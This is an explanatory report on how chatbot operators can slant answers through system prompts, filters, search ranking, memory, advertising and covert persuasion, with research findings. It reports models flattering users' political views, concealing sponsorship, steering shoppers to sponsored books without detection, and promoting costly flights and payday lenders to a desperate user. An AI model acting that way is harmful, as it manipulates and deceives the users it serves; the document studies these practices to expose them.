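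A company that rents a model can add its own instructions beneath the developer's. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that each party usually sees only its own instructions, and that users usually see none. When the researchers told six commercial models who the audience was, for instance a Christian, the models described social groups with more bias if this information was in the system prompt than if it was in the user's message. A company that adds such details to be helpful may therefore introduce a bias that nobody has checked.

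Some companies publish their system prompts. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* promises that the company will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The *Model Spec* (2025) also commits OpenAI to being open about significant changes it makes through system messages or because of local law. Outsiders can't confirm from a published prompt alone that the company is using that version.

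They can look for its effects instead. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, put the same general questions to a model repeatedly, before and after changing its system prompt. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers averaged the lists for each period, measured how similar the two averages were, and then shuffled the answers between the periods many times to see what chance would produce:

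p = number of shuffles with a similarity as low as the real one, or lower ÷ number of shuffles

A p-value below 0.05 means the answers changed more than chance would usually explain. The test was correct in 95 to 98% of trials with religious prompts, and in 98 to 100% of trials with prompts that told the model to let a conspiracy theory influence its answers without mentioning it.

In real use, this test would raise many false alarms, because even a typo in a system prompt can trigger it. It also detects only changes, so it would miss a slant that had been there since the product launched.

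A filter is a separate program that checks the question before the model receives it, or the answer before the user sees it. Building a good one takes some expertise, but the company can then switch it on or off. Filters are often easier to notice than system prompts. Ball and Hackemann cite Financial Times journalists who watched a Chinese chatbot replace an answer critical of President Xi Jinping with a refusal. A filter that quietly rewrote a sentence would be much harder to notice.

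### Search and source ranking

Many chatbots search the web before they answer. Whoever runs the search decides which pages the chatbot can find and in what order they appear, and could remove one side's websites or move them down the list. This takes effect at once and does not require changing the model. Ball and Hackemann's table omits it, but this step may be one of the most useful to a controller, because an answer with links looks checkable.

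The model then chooses which pages to cite, and its choices can favor one political side even when the search results are balanced. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. For each of five questions about the 2026 midterm elections, every model received the same ten results. Nine were evenly divided among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and the tenth contained a false claim or conspiracy theory. All six models favored left-leaning publishers, on average, among the first three sources they cited.

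Readers can't see which pages the search left out or the model ignored. Hagar could see them because the experiment used fixed search results and open software around the models. The experiment shows how the models choose among pages, but not which pages ChatGPT's own search gives them.

### Personalization

A chatbot with a memory feature stores facts about a user and adds them to later conversations. Hagar tested the effect of a single stored sentence, without telling the models how to use it. A sentence saying the user liked a publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. A sentence identifying the user as a Republican moved the citations to the political right, by about as much as swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in one of every five answers. Neither identifying the user as a Democrat nor mentioning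 a houseplant on the user's desk had a clear effect.

Another sentence said that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With that sentence, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false or conspiratorial article in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. A citation puts the article in front of someone who may be inclined to believe it, even if the answer doesn't endorse it. OpenAI's models never cited these articles.

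Nobody told the models to do this, but a company could do it deliberately by editing the stored sentence or telling the model how to act on it. The change would cost little and take effect from the next question. The company could also limit it to certain users, such as undecided voters in one state. Users can often view and delete some of their stored memories, but that doesn't show them how the system uses the rest.

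People also reveal their politics as they chat. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from six developers, in which the users differed only in political identity. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 moved towards the user's view, while Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time, and almost never with anyone else. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, moved towards conservatives but not towards liberals. All six systems agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so even those that took no position on abortion were able to take sides.

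Simple tests can miss such differences between users. On a scale from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (always legal), a chatbot that refuses to answer anyone, one that gives everyone a balanced answer and one that agrees with whichever side the user is on can all have an average score of 5.

Auditors can get around this by posing as different users, as Timoneda did. Leaving out the user's identity does not make an audit neutral. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that models' apparent lean to the left collapsed, and in several cases reversed, when the person asking was explicitly conservative. Making the person explicitly progressive changed almost nothing, which suggests that the models had already assumed the auditor was progressive when no identity was given.

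### How far does a controller's command go?

Ball and Hackemann don't ask for alignment research to stop. The methods that could hide a political opinion also make it harder for terrorists to get help from a chatbot, and faulty safeguards have already played a part in reported suicides. They expect alignment to matter more as AI systems act with less human supervision.

They also consider the libertarian argument that perhaps nobody should decide what adults may ask an AI model, just as nobody expects Microsoft to check what people write in Word. On this view, tricks that get around a model's restrictions protect freedom, much as virtual private networks help people evade internet censorship.

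Ball and Hackemann are right to reject a halt. System prompts and keyword filters are the cheapest tools for a censor, and they need little further research. A government can also ban foreign chatbots. A halt would therefore give up a lot of safety and leave would-be censors with most of what they need, although better filters would help them.

Companies also have imperfect control over their models. Peter (2025), in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, notes that chatbots often do things their makers didn't want. Changes can have side effects, as when an instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led Grok to praise Hitler. When a company releases a model's weights, others can retrain it. Soon after the Chinese model DeepSeek was released, the American company Perplexity retrained it to remove its censorship.

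This offers users only limited protection. As Peter acknowledges, reaching a large audience with a retrained model takes expensive infrastructure, and retraining may get harder as companies improve their control. A controller also doesn't need to slant every answer. If most answers about abortion are slanted, a few that go the other way won't cancel the effect.

### Deliberate steering and unintended bias

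Steering is deliberate when someone who controls the system wants a slant and acts to produce it. Bias can also arise without the controller wanting it, from the mix of opinions on the web, raters' tastes or sycophancy, a model's learned habit of agreeing with users. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* finds that state control of the press affects models through their training data, so bias may even come from a foreign government. Unintended bias can mislead just as many readers, but only deliberate steering lets someone choose which candidate benefits.

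The direction of a model's slant is weak evidence of intent. Its answers may favor its maker's country because managers decided they should, or because its raters share opinions common there. Bladon and Bent say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The timing and narrowness of a change are more useful clues to its cause. Suppose that a chatbot's answers about one senator become much kinder overnight, with no new model, while its answers about the other 99 stay the same. Web text and raters' tastes rarely have such a sudden, narrow effect, so a new instruction or filter is the more likely cause. A mild lean across many issues that was already there after pretraining looks more like a product of the web text. Even a sudden, narrow change can be a mistake, though, as when a filter meant to block threats against a senator blocks all criticism of that senator.

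Proof of intent usually has to come from inside the company, through the prompt, the instructions to raters, staff messages or testimony. According to Timoneda, neither OpenAI's published Model Spec nor Anthropic's published account of its even-handedness testing specifies how a chatbot should treat someone whose politics it has guessed. Claude's tendency to answer strong conservatives about abortion could therefore be an unintended result of training or an undisclosed choice, and the experiment can't show which.

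A company's response to learning of a bias is also evidence of whether the bias is deliberate. If the company could easily fix it but leaves it alone because it likes the result, the bias is no longer an accident. A developer might also secretly train a model to favor one party. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) found in *Unknown Unknowns* that hidden agendas are hard to catch in audits when they show up only rarely.

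## How does advertising make money from answers, and what pressure does it create?

Advertisers will pay a company to slant what people read, so it can have a reason to do so even without a political motive. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, saw this problem before they had a business, when they were graduate students at Stanford. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), which described their prototype, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

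Their example was a search for "cellular phone". One of the prototype's top results was a study of how phone calls distract drivers, and they thought a search engine that sold ads to phone companies would struggle to justify that result to its advertisers. They also described a major search engine that failed to return an airline's home page for a search on the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad tied to that search, and a better search engine might have made the ad unnecessary.

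Brin and Page expected users to object if a search engine openly sold its top places. They worried more about small biases, such as adding a little to friendly companies' scores and subtracting a little from competitors', because even experts would have trouble detecting them.

### Google's record since 1998

The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* notes that Google now earns most of its revenue from ads. Google has always said that nobody can buy a higher place in its ordinary results, and neither of the two big competition cases described below found otherwise.

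Google's search ads have come to look more like the results. Google used to put them on a colored background. In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned search companies that the features separating ads from results had become less noticeable. Google soon replaced the background with a small yellow "Ad" label, which turned green in 2016, the same color as the web addresses next to it. In 2020 the label on desktop computers became plain black text, and Google put small site logos in the same position beside ordinary results. After complaints, it said it would experiment with the design again. It has since partly reversed the trend, adding a "Sponsored" label in 2022 and a button for hiding ads in 2025.

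In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own price-comparison service over competing ones. These services show what different shops charge for a product. Google put its own at or near the top of the page, with pictures, while its ranking software pushed competitors down. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked competitor appeared, on average, only on page four. From 2013 European shops had to pay to appear in Google's service, so the results it favored were also ads.

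Google argued that shoppers preferred links to products over links to another comparison site. The FTC had accepted a similar argument in 2013, when it closed its own inquiry because the changes could plausibly count as improvements. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

In August 2024 US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. His ruling cites a 2020 Google study which found that the company wouldn't lose search revenue if it made its results significantly worse. This means that fear of losing users was putting little pressure on Google. The study doesn't prove that Google did make its results worse, and the judge thought its search engine was the best available.

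Advertisers had little protection either. A Google executive testified that the company had adjusted its ad auctions to raise prices by about 5%, and sometimes by 10%, usually without telling advertisers. In a 2019 email that became evidence, Ben Gomes, then head of search, complained that his team was getting too involved with ads. At the time, the ads side was short of its revenue target and wanted more searches. Google denies that ads influence its ordinary results.

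Brin and Page were about half right. The cases show little sign that advertisers bought better treatment in the ordinary results. Google mostly used its position to favor its own services and to charge advertisers more, so advertisers were among those harmed.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads appear only on the free plan and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the US. People on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI doesn't show ads to anyone it believes is under 18, and its rules keep ads away from conversations about health, mental health or politics. At first only logged-in users saw ads, but by May US advertisers could also reach logged-out users, according to Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'*.

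Suppose a user asks for an easy dinner for six guests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes what happens next, roughly in this order:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then looks for ads that match.
2. A language model interprets the conversation and nominates some of those ads.
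3. Filters check whether each ad is relevant, likely to interest the user and allowed by OpenAI's policies, and whether the advertiser has money left in its budget.
4. An auction picks the ad and sets the price.
5. A last check can block an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise it appears below the answer, with a neutral introduction written by another model.

Advertisers can describe the conversations in which they'd like their ads to appear, but this doesn't guarantee that they will. If the user has left personalization on, past chats also influence which ads are shown. Advertisers never see the chats and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks.

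The auction is a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers. It doesn't give a formula, but the usual one in search advertising is:

score = bid × relevance

price per click = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

Here is how that would work for the dinner question, with invented bidders and numbers:

| Bidder | Maximum bid per click | Relevance (0 to 1) | Score |
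|---|---|---|---|
| Meal-kit company | $3.00 | 0.8 | 2.40 |
| Supermarket | $4.00 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Airline | $5.00 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

The meal-kit company wins with the lowest bid. It pays 2.00 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 per click, which is the bid that would have tied with the supermarket. Its own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it has little reason to bid less than a click is worth to it. (That reasoning is weaker when several ads share one space, a format that OpenAI has begun to test, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*.)

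If OpenAI chose ads by bid alone, the airline would win. But hardly anyone planning a dinner would click on its ad, so OpenAI would earn almost nothing if the airline pays by the click. Weighting by relevance therefore suits both OpenAI and the user, up to a point.

It also lets OpenAI raise prices in a way advertisers can't see. If OpenAI rated the supermarket's relevance at 0.55 instead of 0.5, the supermarket's score would rise to 2.20, and the meal-kit company would pay $2.75 for the same click. One method described at the Google trial worked much like this, by raising the runner-up's score. There is no evidence that OpenAI does the same.

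OpenAI promises that ads never influence ChatGPT's answers. The ad system runs on separate services, models and code, so the model that writes the answer doesn't need to know which ad will appear under it. This is a good design, but OpenAI could change it. A company can also tell its chatbot to promote a product. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites experiments in which a gentle instruction was enough to make most of 23 models recommend a sponsored flight at about twice the price.

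### Fast growth, poor returns

OpenAI had no advertising business when it announced its plans to sell ads on 16 January 2026. According to PPC Land, it launched at $60 per thousand views with a minimum commitment of $200,000, which kept small companies out. In May it let advertisers pay by the click and let US businesses buy ads without going through a salesperson.

The growth of ChatGPT advertising is usually measured by annualized revenue, which projects the current pace over a full year. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*, citing Reuters, reports that this passed $100 million within six weeks. It reached $1 billion by 31 August, when ads were running in more than 40 countries, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October ads were running in 89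 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave the newest figure for ChatGPT ads, which were bringing in revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year. That rate includes the Cyber Monday shopping rush, and it was $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

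Advertisers have done less well. Just before the August announcement, ad agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that ChatGPT ads weren't performing (MediaPost, *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*, 2026). The best evidence comes from an October 2026 working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, who used sales data from 1,898 online shops. In the United States, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought in $0.89 in sales on average, against $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad (described in Rijo, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, 2026).

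The largest advertising account whose prices are public paid $1.72 per click for ChatGPT ads, nearly twice the average sales per visit. For the ads to return as much per dollar as Google's, a click would have to cost about $0.26. One account may not be typical, and a shop may value a new customer at more than the first sale. OpenAI cites an online retailer that made three dollars in sales for every dollar it spent, but OpenAI chose that example.

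Kaiser and Schulze also checked whether ads had changed the rest of the product. OpenAI introduced ads country by country, and the European Union had none until just after the period they studied, so it served as the comparison. Within each shop, they compared weekly unpaid visits from ChatGPT with those from Google search. When ads arrived, ChatGPT's unpaid referrals to shops fell by an estimated 6 to 8%. This could mean that ads drew clicks away from the links in the answer, that people used ChatGPT less for shopping, or that the answers changed. The visitors who still came bought at the same rate as before, which doesn't establish which explanation is right.

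Ads also don't yet pay for the free service. The paper puts ad revenue at about $1 a year per free user and the cost of running the model at about $5. Revenue has grown since then, but even the Cyber Monday pace comes to only about $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply about $40 per free user.

### Who gets the ads

In August 2026 Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published an audit, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they set up 91 simulated accounts based on the income and racial makeup of real neighborhoods, and held more than 127,000 conversations. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, about three per hundred conversations.

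Accounts from lower-income areas were more likely to get ads. The odds of seeing an ad were about 2% lower for every additional $1,000 of median household income. If that pattern holds across the whole range, an account from an area $50,000 richer had odds about 36% as high (0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times). The researchers found no significant difference by race, but warned that their sample was too small to rule one out.

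The researchers couldn't tell why income mattered. OpenAI's system may have directed more ads to poorer users, advertisers may have targeted them, or simulated users with different incomes may have talked about different things. The gap is probably wider among real users, because richer people can more easily afford a plan without ads.

The ads were clearly separate from the text of the answers, which supports OpenAI's claim about layout. Testing whether ads influence the recommendations in the answers would require a different experiment.

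### What other companies do

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compiled the companies' official positions as of May 2026:

| Company | Product | Position on advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Google | AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some countries, inside the AI summary |
| Microsoft | Copilot | Ads below the answer, chosen using the whole conversation, with a line explaining the connection |
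| Meta | Meta AI | No paid places in answers disclosed, but chats may influence ads across Meta's other apps |
| xAI | Grok | No official documents found on ads inside the chatbot |
| Anthropic | Claude | No ads beside conversations, no influence by advertisers, no unrequested product placement |

Google's policy depends on the product. It extended ads in AI Overviews to desktop computers in May 2025, but in January 2026 it said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). xAI's position is less clear. The company has been silent on the subject, but Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, according to the Financial Times.

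A chatbot can support an advertising business without showing ads itself, as Meta AI does. Someone who asks it about a baby's sleep may later see ads for cots on Instagram without realising why.

Anthropic's promise goes furthest and removes one motive for slanting answers, but others remain, since any company may want its chatbot to speak well of its own products. The promise is also only a policy, which Anthropic could change. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. OpenAI was selling ads less than two years later.

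### Will the ads stay out of the answers?

The main argument for ads is that somebody has to pay for free chatbots. The R Street Institute's *Limiting Advertising on AI Platforms Would Be a Mistake* argues that ads move the cost from users to businesses, and that restricting them would lead to higher and tighter paywalls. Friar made a similar case at Davos, saying that OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'*, 2026). A student who can't afford a subscription is probably better off with a good chatbot that shows meal-kit ads than with no chatbot.

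Defenders can add that biased answers would be bad for business. People ask ChatGPT for advice because they trust it, and many would leave if they found out it was recommending whatever paid best. That threat is more credible than it was for Google, because ChatGPT has real competitors and has been losing market share to them.

Users can only punish a bias they can see, and an answer that recommends the second-best laptop looks like any other answer. The lawyer dfewer argues in *Advertising Will Change AI* that ads give the developer a second customer, the advertiser, who brings in most of the money. The developer then gradually shifts from improving the tool for its users to shaping those users to suit advertisers.

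Google changed its ad labels gradually, and no single redesign made its ads look like results. OpenAI is changing its advertising faster. In February it promised to guard against narrow targeting, and by August it was offering "custom audiences", a feature that on other platforms usually lets an advertiser target a list of particular people. In September OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of sponsored agents, chatbots that speak for a business and that users can talk to after clicking an ad. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reported that in October ads began to appear while users wait for ChatGPT to finish working. OpenAI also plans ad formats that are "more native" to ChatGPT.

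None of this breaks the promise about answers, but it does show what the company does when it wants more revenue, and it will want a lot more if ads are to bring in $40 per user instead of $1. Clicks on a box below the answer are worth little to advertisers. The obvious way to make ads worth more is to put the product into the answer, but Kaiser and Schulze think ChatGPT could lose its users' trust that way. OpenAI may well decide the risk is too great, but the temptation will grow if the boxes keep disappointing advertisers.

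Qiu and Mei point out that naming a product is only the most visible kind of commercial influence. A chatbot could also present a whole category favorably, for instance by dwelling on the convenience of meal kits and not their price. It could lead the user towards a purchase or, over many conversations, change what the user likes. They define the influence of any such change on a user in a given situation as:

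influence = chance of recommending or choosing the product with the change − chance without it

A "sponsored" label marks a box as an ad but doesn't show users this difference. Only someone who can run the system both ways can measure it properly.

Advertising can also change a chatbot without biasing any single answer. Longer and more frequent conversations create more places for ads, so a company could train its model to be a little warmer, or to end each recipe by offering to write a shopping list, to keep users talking and steer them towards buying something. Every answer would still be accurate, and many users would be pleased. OpenAI promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts trust ahead of revenue, but outsiders can't confirm this by reading answers one at a time.

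They could partly test for this by asking the same shopping questions thousands of times from free accounts and from paid accounts that carry no ads. If the free answers named advertisers more often, or were longer and included more follow-up questions, that would be a reason for suspicion, provided both plans used the same model. The test would miss a slant that OpenAI had trained into the model for everyone.

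## Can a chatbot steer what people buy without their noticing?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has slanted its chatbot's shopping advice. But researchers can build their own shopping chatbot, tell it to favor certain products and watch what customers do. In the most thorough of these experiments, most people picked a sponsored product when the chatbot pushed it, and fewer than a quarter noticed any bias.

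### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software secretly picked a random fifth of the titles shown to each person and treated them as sponsored. Because the selection was random, about 20% of people should choose a sponsored book without promotion.

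Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each time the chatbot looked for books, it received the five closest matches, one of them sponsored. The researchers compared five versions of the shop:

- **Search with placement:** two sponsored books, unlabelled, came first on every page of ten results.
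- **Chat with placement:** the sponsored book came first in the chatbot's row of suggestions, with a neutral description.
- **Persuasion:** the researchers also told the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- **Persuasion with labels:** participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed persuasion:** the researchers told the model to persuade people without letting them notice.

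Afterwards, participants said whether the system had seemed biased or had pushed any books. Anyone who said yes then named the books they thought it had favored. Their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored, so someone who named three books and was right about two scored 67%. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Average detection score |
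|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot didn't by itself make people much easier to steer. The gap between the two was 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Telling the model to persuade added 34.4 points. This may help explain the poor returns on ChatGPT's ads, which sit in a box below an answer that doesn't promote the advertised products.

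DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News persuaded 3 to 28% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they counted viewers. By the same calculation, the chatbot persuaded about 47% of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book: (61.2 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8). But a choice between two promising novels is much easier to change than a vote.

Concealment lowered the sponsor's result by about 20 points but also roughly halved the detection score. The share of people who reported any bias fell to 14.6%, which isn't clearly different from the 10.7% in the chat that described every book neutrally. The open pitch would work better for a seller who wants a single sale, but a company that needs its users to come back every day might prefer the concealed one. The concealed and labelled versions ran two weeks after the other three, with new participants,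 so comparisons between the two rounds are slightly less reliable than comparisons within them.

### Praise for one book, faint praise for the rest

Salvi and colleagues had three AI models sort the chatbots' book descriptions by sales technique, and counted a technique only when all three agreed. In the persuasion version, the chatbots used superlatives and emotional language for nearly every sponsored book. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they were 65 percentage points more likely to connect a sponsored book to the user's tastes. They seldom invented a rating or an award, but they often made claims about a book's reputation that nobody could check from the catalog.

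The chatbots also presented the alternatives less favorably. Unsponsored books were 55 points more likely to come with a caveat or warning, and 42 points more likely to get a description that gave no reason to read them. Conversations that used these techniques more were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own techniques and may have adapted them to users who were already half convinced.

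Still, it suggests why so few people noticed. Most shoppers recognize gushing praise as a sales pitch, but a lukewarm sentence about a competing book looks like honest criticism. When told to hide their intentions, the models cut the gap in flat descriptions from 42 points to 8, but they kept most of the caveats. An auditor checking these conversations for false statements would have found very few.

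### Do "Sponsored" labels help?

The researchers had predicted that labels and a warning would make people less likely to choose sponsored books. The share who chose them fell by 5.7 points, but the margin of error runs from a drop of about 15 points to a rise of about 4. Labels may help a little, but even a drop of about 15 points would leave persuasion far more effective than placement.

About 60% of the people who saw the warning and the labels still reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's advice. Because the shop had been open about the promotion, some people may instead have noticed it without considering it biased. If so, the detection scores understate how much people noticed, perhaps in the other versions too.

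Two experiments from 2024 had already shown how weak ad labels can be as protection. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built an imitation of ChatGPT that worked product mentions into its answers, and 179 people used it for tasks such as planning meals. For some of them, a small "Sponsored" link appeared under each answer that contained an ad. About half of that group didn't notice the link. Hardly anyone clicked on it, and more people tried to control the ads by asking the chatbot to stop.

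Most participants in the groups with ads noticed brand names, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One said of the chatbot, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." With GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models that Tang and colleagues tested, people found answers with unlabelled ads more credible and helpful than answers with no ads. Labelling the ads reduced their trust in the chatbot. The study measured opinions of the chatbot, not purchases, so it can't show whether the ads would have sold anything.

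*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to steer people towards one of two products in an imaginary purchase. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the chatbot had promoted the other product. In this simpler setting, 61% noticed the steering, far more than in the book experiment. The steering still influenced them, but less than it influenced the people who hadn't noticed.

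Labels could also affect where companies put their ads. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people made 18,576 judgments of answers that differed only in the position of an ad. Labelling the ad shifted their preferred position towards the end of the answer. A company that has to label its ads therefore has some reason to keep them out of the advice itself. Advertisers will often want the opposite, because people tended to dislike the most visible positions.

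### What people did once they knew

Before revealing the sponsorship, Salvi and colleagues offered each participant a dollar for the book they had chosen. They then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and made the offer again. Across all five versions of the experiment, 35.6% kept the book the first time and 31.6% the second. In the three persuasion groups, about five in six of those who kept their book the first time kept it again after the explanation.

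The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbots had really convinced people. A simpler explanation is that the sponsored book, picked at random from five close matches, was probably about as good as the others, so people had little reason to give it up. A real sponsor, by contrast, may pay for promotion because its product is more expensive or worse. Nearly two-thirds of participants also took the dollar at the first offer, although the average book cost $7.40, so most can't have cared much about their choice.

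The news did bother some people. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. Before the news, people whom the chatbot had pushed towards sponsored books rated their experience as highly as people in the neutral chat, at 4.16 out of 5. This weakens the argument that customers would punish a company for biased recommendations, since these customers were satisfied until they learned about the bias.

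### Will a model take the sponsor's side?

The chatbots in the book experiment had instructions to persuade. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when the operator only suggests favoring a sponsor. They had 23 models act as the assistant on a flight-booking site, where the operator used the system prompt to request priority for certain airlines but didn't require it. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price.

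Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. Their makers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

The models also treated customers differently depending on how rich they seemed. On average they recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users whose job or circumstances suggested money, and to 48.6% of those who seemed poor. To study this more closely, Wu and colleagues gave models the user's wealth and the site's commission and fitted an equation, which in simplified form is:

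log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = a − b × (extra price ÷ user's wealth) + c × commission in dollars

Log-odds express a probability in a form that suits this kind of equation. Here a is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, b measures how much the cost to the user reduces the chance of that recommendation, and c measures how much the company's earnings increase it. For most models b was positive, while c was less consistent.

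*Just Ask for a Table* repeated these experiments with 12 models. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the sponsored share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations by only a few percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it from between 10 and 15% to around 90%. The model mostly followed the suggestion unless the user plainly couldn't afford the flight, and evidently didn't work out what the company would earn.

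In another test, the user had already chosen an unsponsored airline and only wanted to book. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and GPT-5.1 did so more than 90% of the time when it reasoned before answering. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices or flight times, but the models didn't disclose the sponsorship in about 65% of the cases where they mentioned the sponsored flight.

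That last figure is uncertain because an AI model did the scoring. When *Just Ask for a Table* had different models judge the same 1,000 replies, one found hidden sponsorship in 5% of them and another in 33%. Even the share of replies that recommended the expensive flight ranged from 47% to 71%, depending on which model judged them.

Telling a chatbot to put customers first may not be enough to make it do so. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended a sponsored flight less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually did the opposite, often recommending the flight more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning recommended it much less often, even when told to serve only the company.

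The last test involved a product likely to harm the user. A person in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt asked the model to promote payday lenders, which make short loans at very high cost, if this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of ten models suggested the lenders in at least 60% of their replies. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 1% or fewer, so a model that follows a sponsor's wishes on flights can still refuse to promote payday lenders.

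### Asking for a table

*Just Ask for a Table* also tested what users can do for themselves. Its researchers added one of four short instructions to the user's request for a flight and counted how often the models still recommended the sponsored one:

| Instruction added by the user | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
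| Disregard any instruction to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

These results hardly depended on which model did the judging. When the operator's system prompt told GPT-4o to serve only the customer, its sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%. The user's request for a table reduced them to zero.

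The title overstates the table's role, though. The best-performing instruction also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and on the open-weight models that rule worked almost as well without a table. The rule works for two similar flights because they differ in little besides price. Someone choosing a novel or a laptop has no such simple rule, and a chatbot could slant the table by choosing which features to list. The user also has to suspect a problem before giving such an instruction.

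Harmful products are the exception. In the repeat of the payday test, the ten open-weight models promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. These counts come from a word search that would also count warnings against such loans, but the researchers read 30 replies and concluded that such miscounts were rare. They didn't test the table request here. They argue that someone desperate for money is in no position to shop around, and a table of payday lenders would still lead to a payday lender.

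### From the laboratory to real shopping

The chatbots in the book study argued for sponsors because researchers told them to. There is no evidence that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or any other major provider gives its chatbot such instructions, so the experiments measure what would happen if one did.

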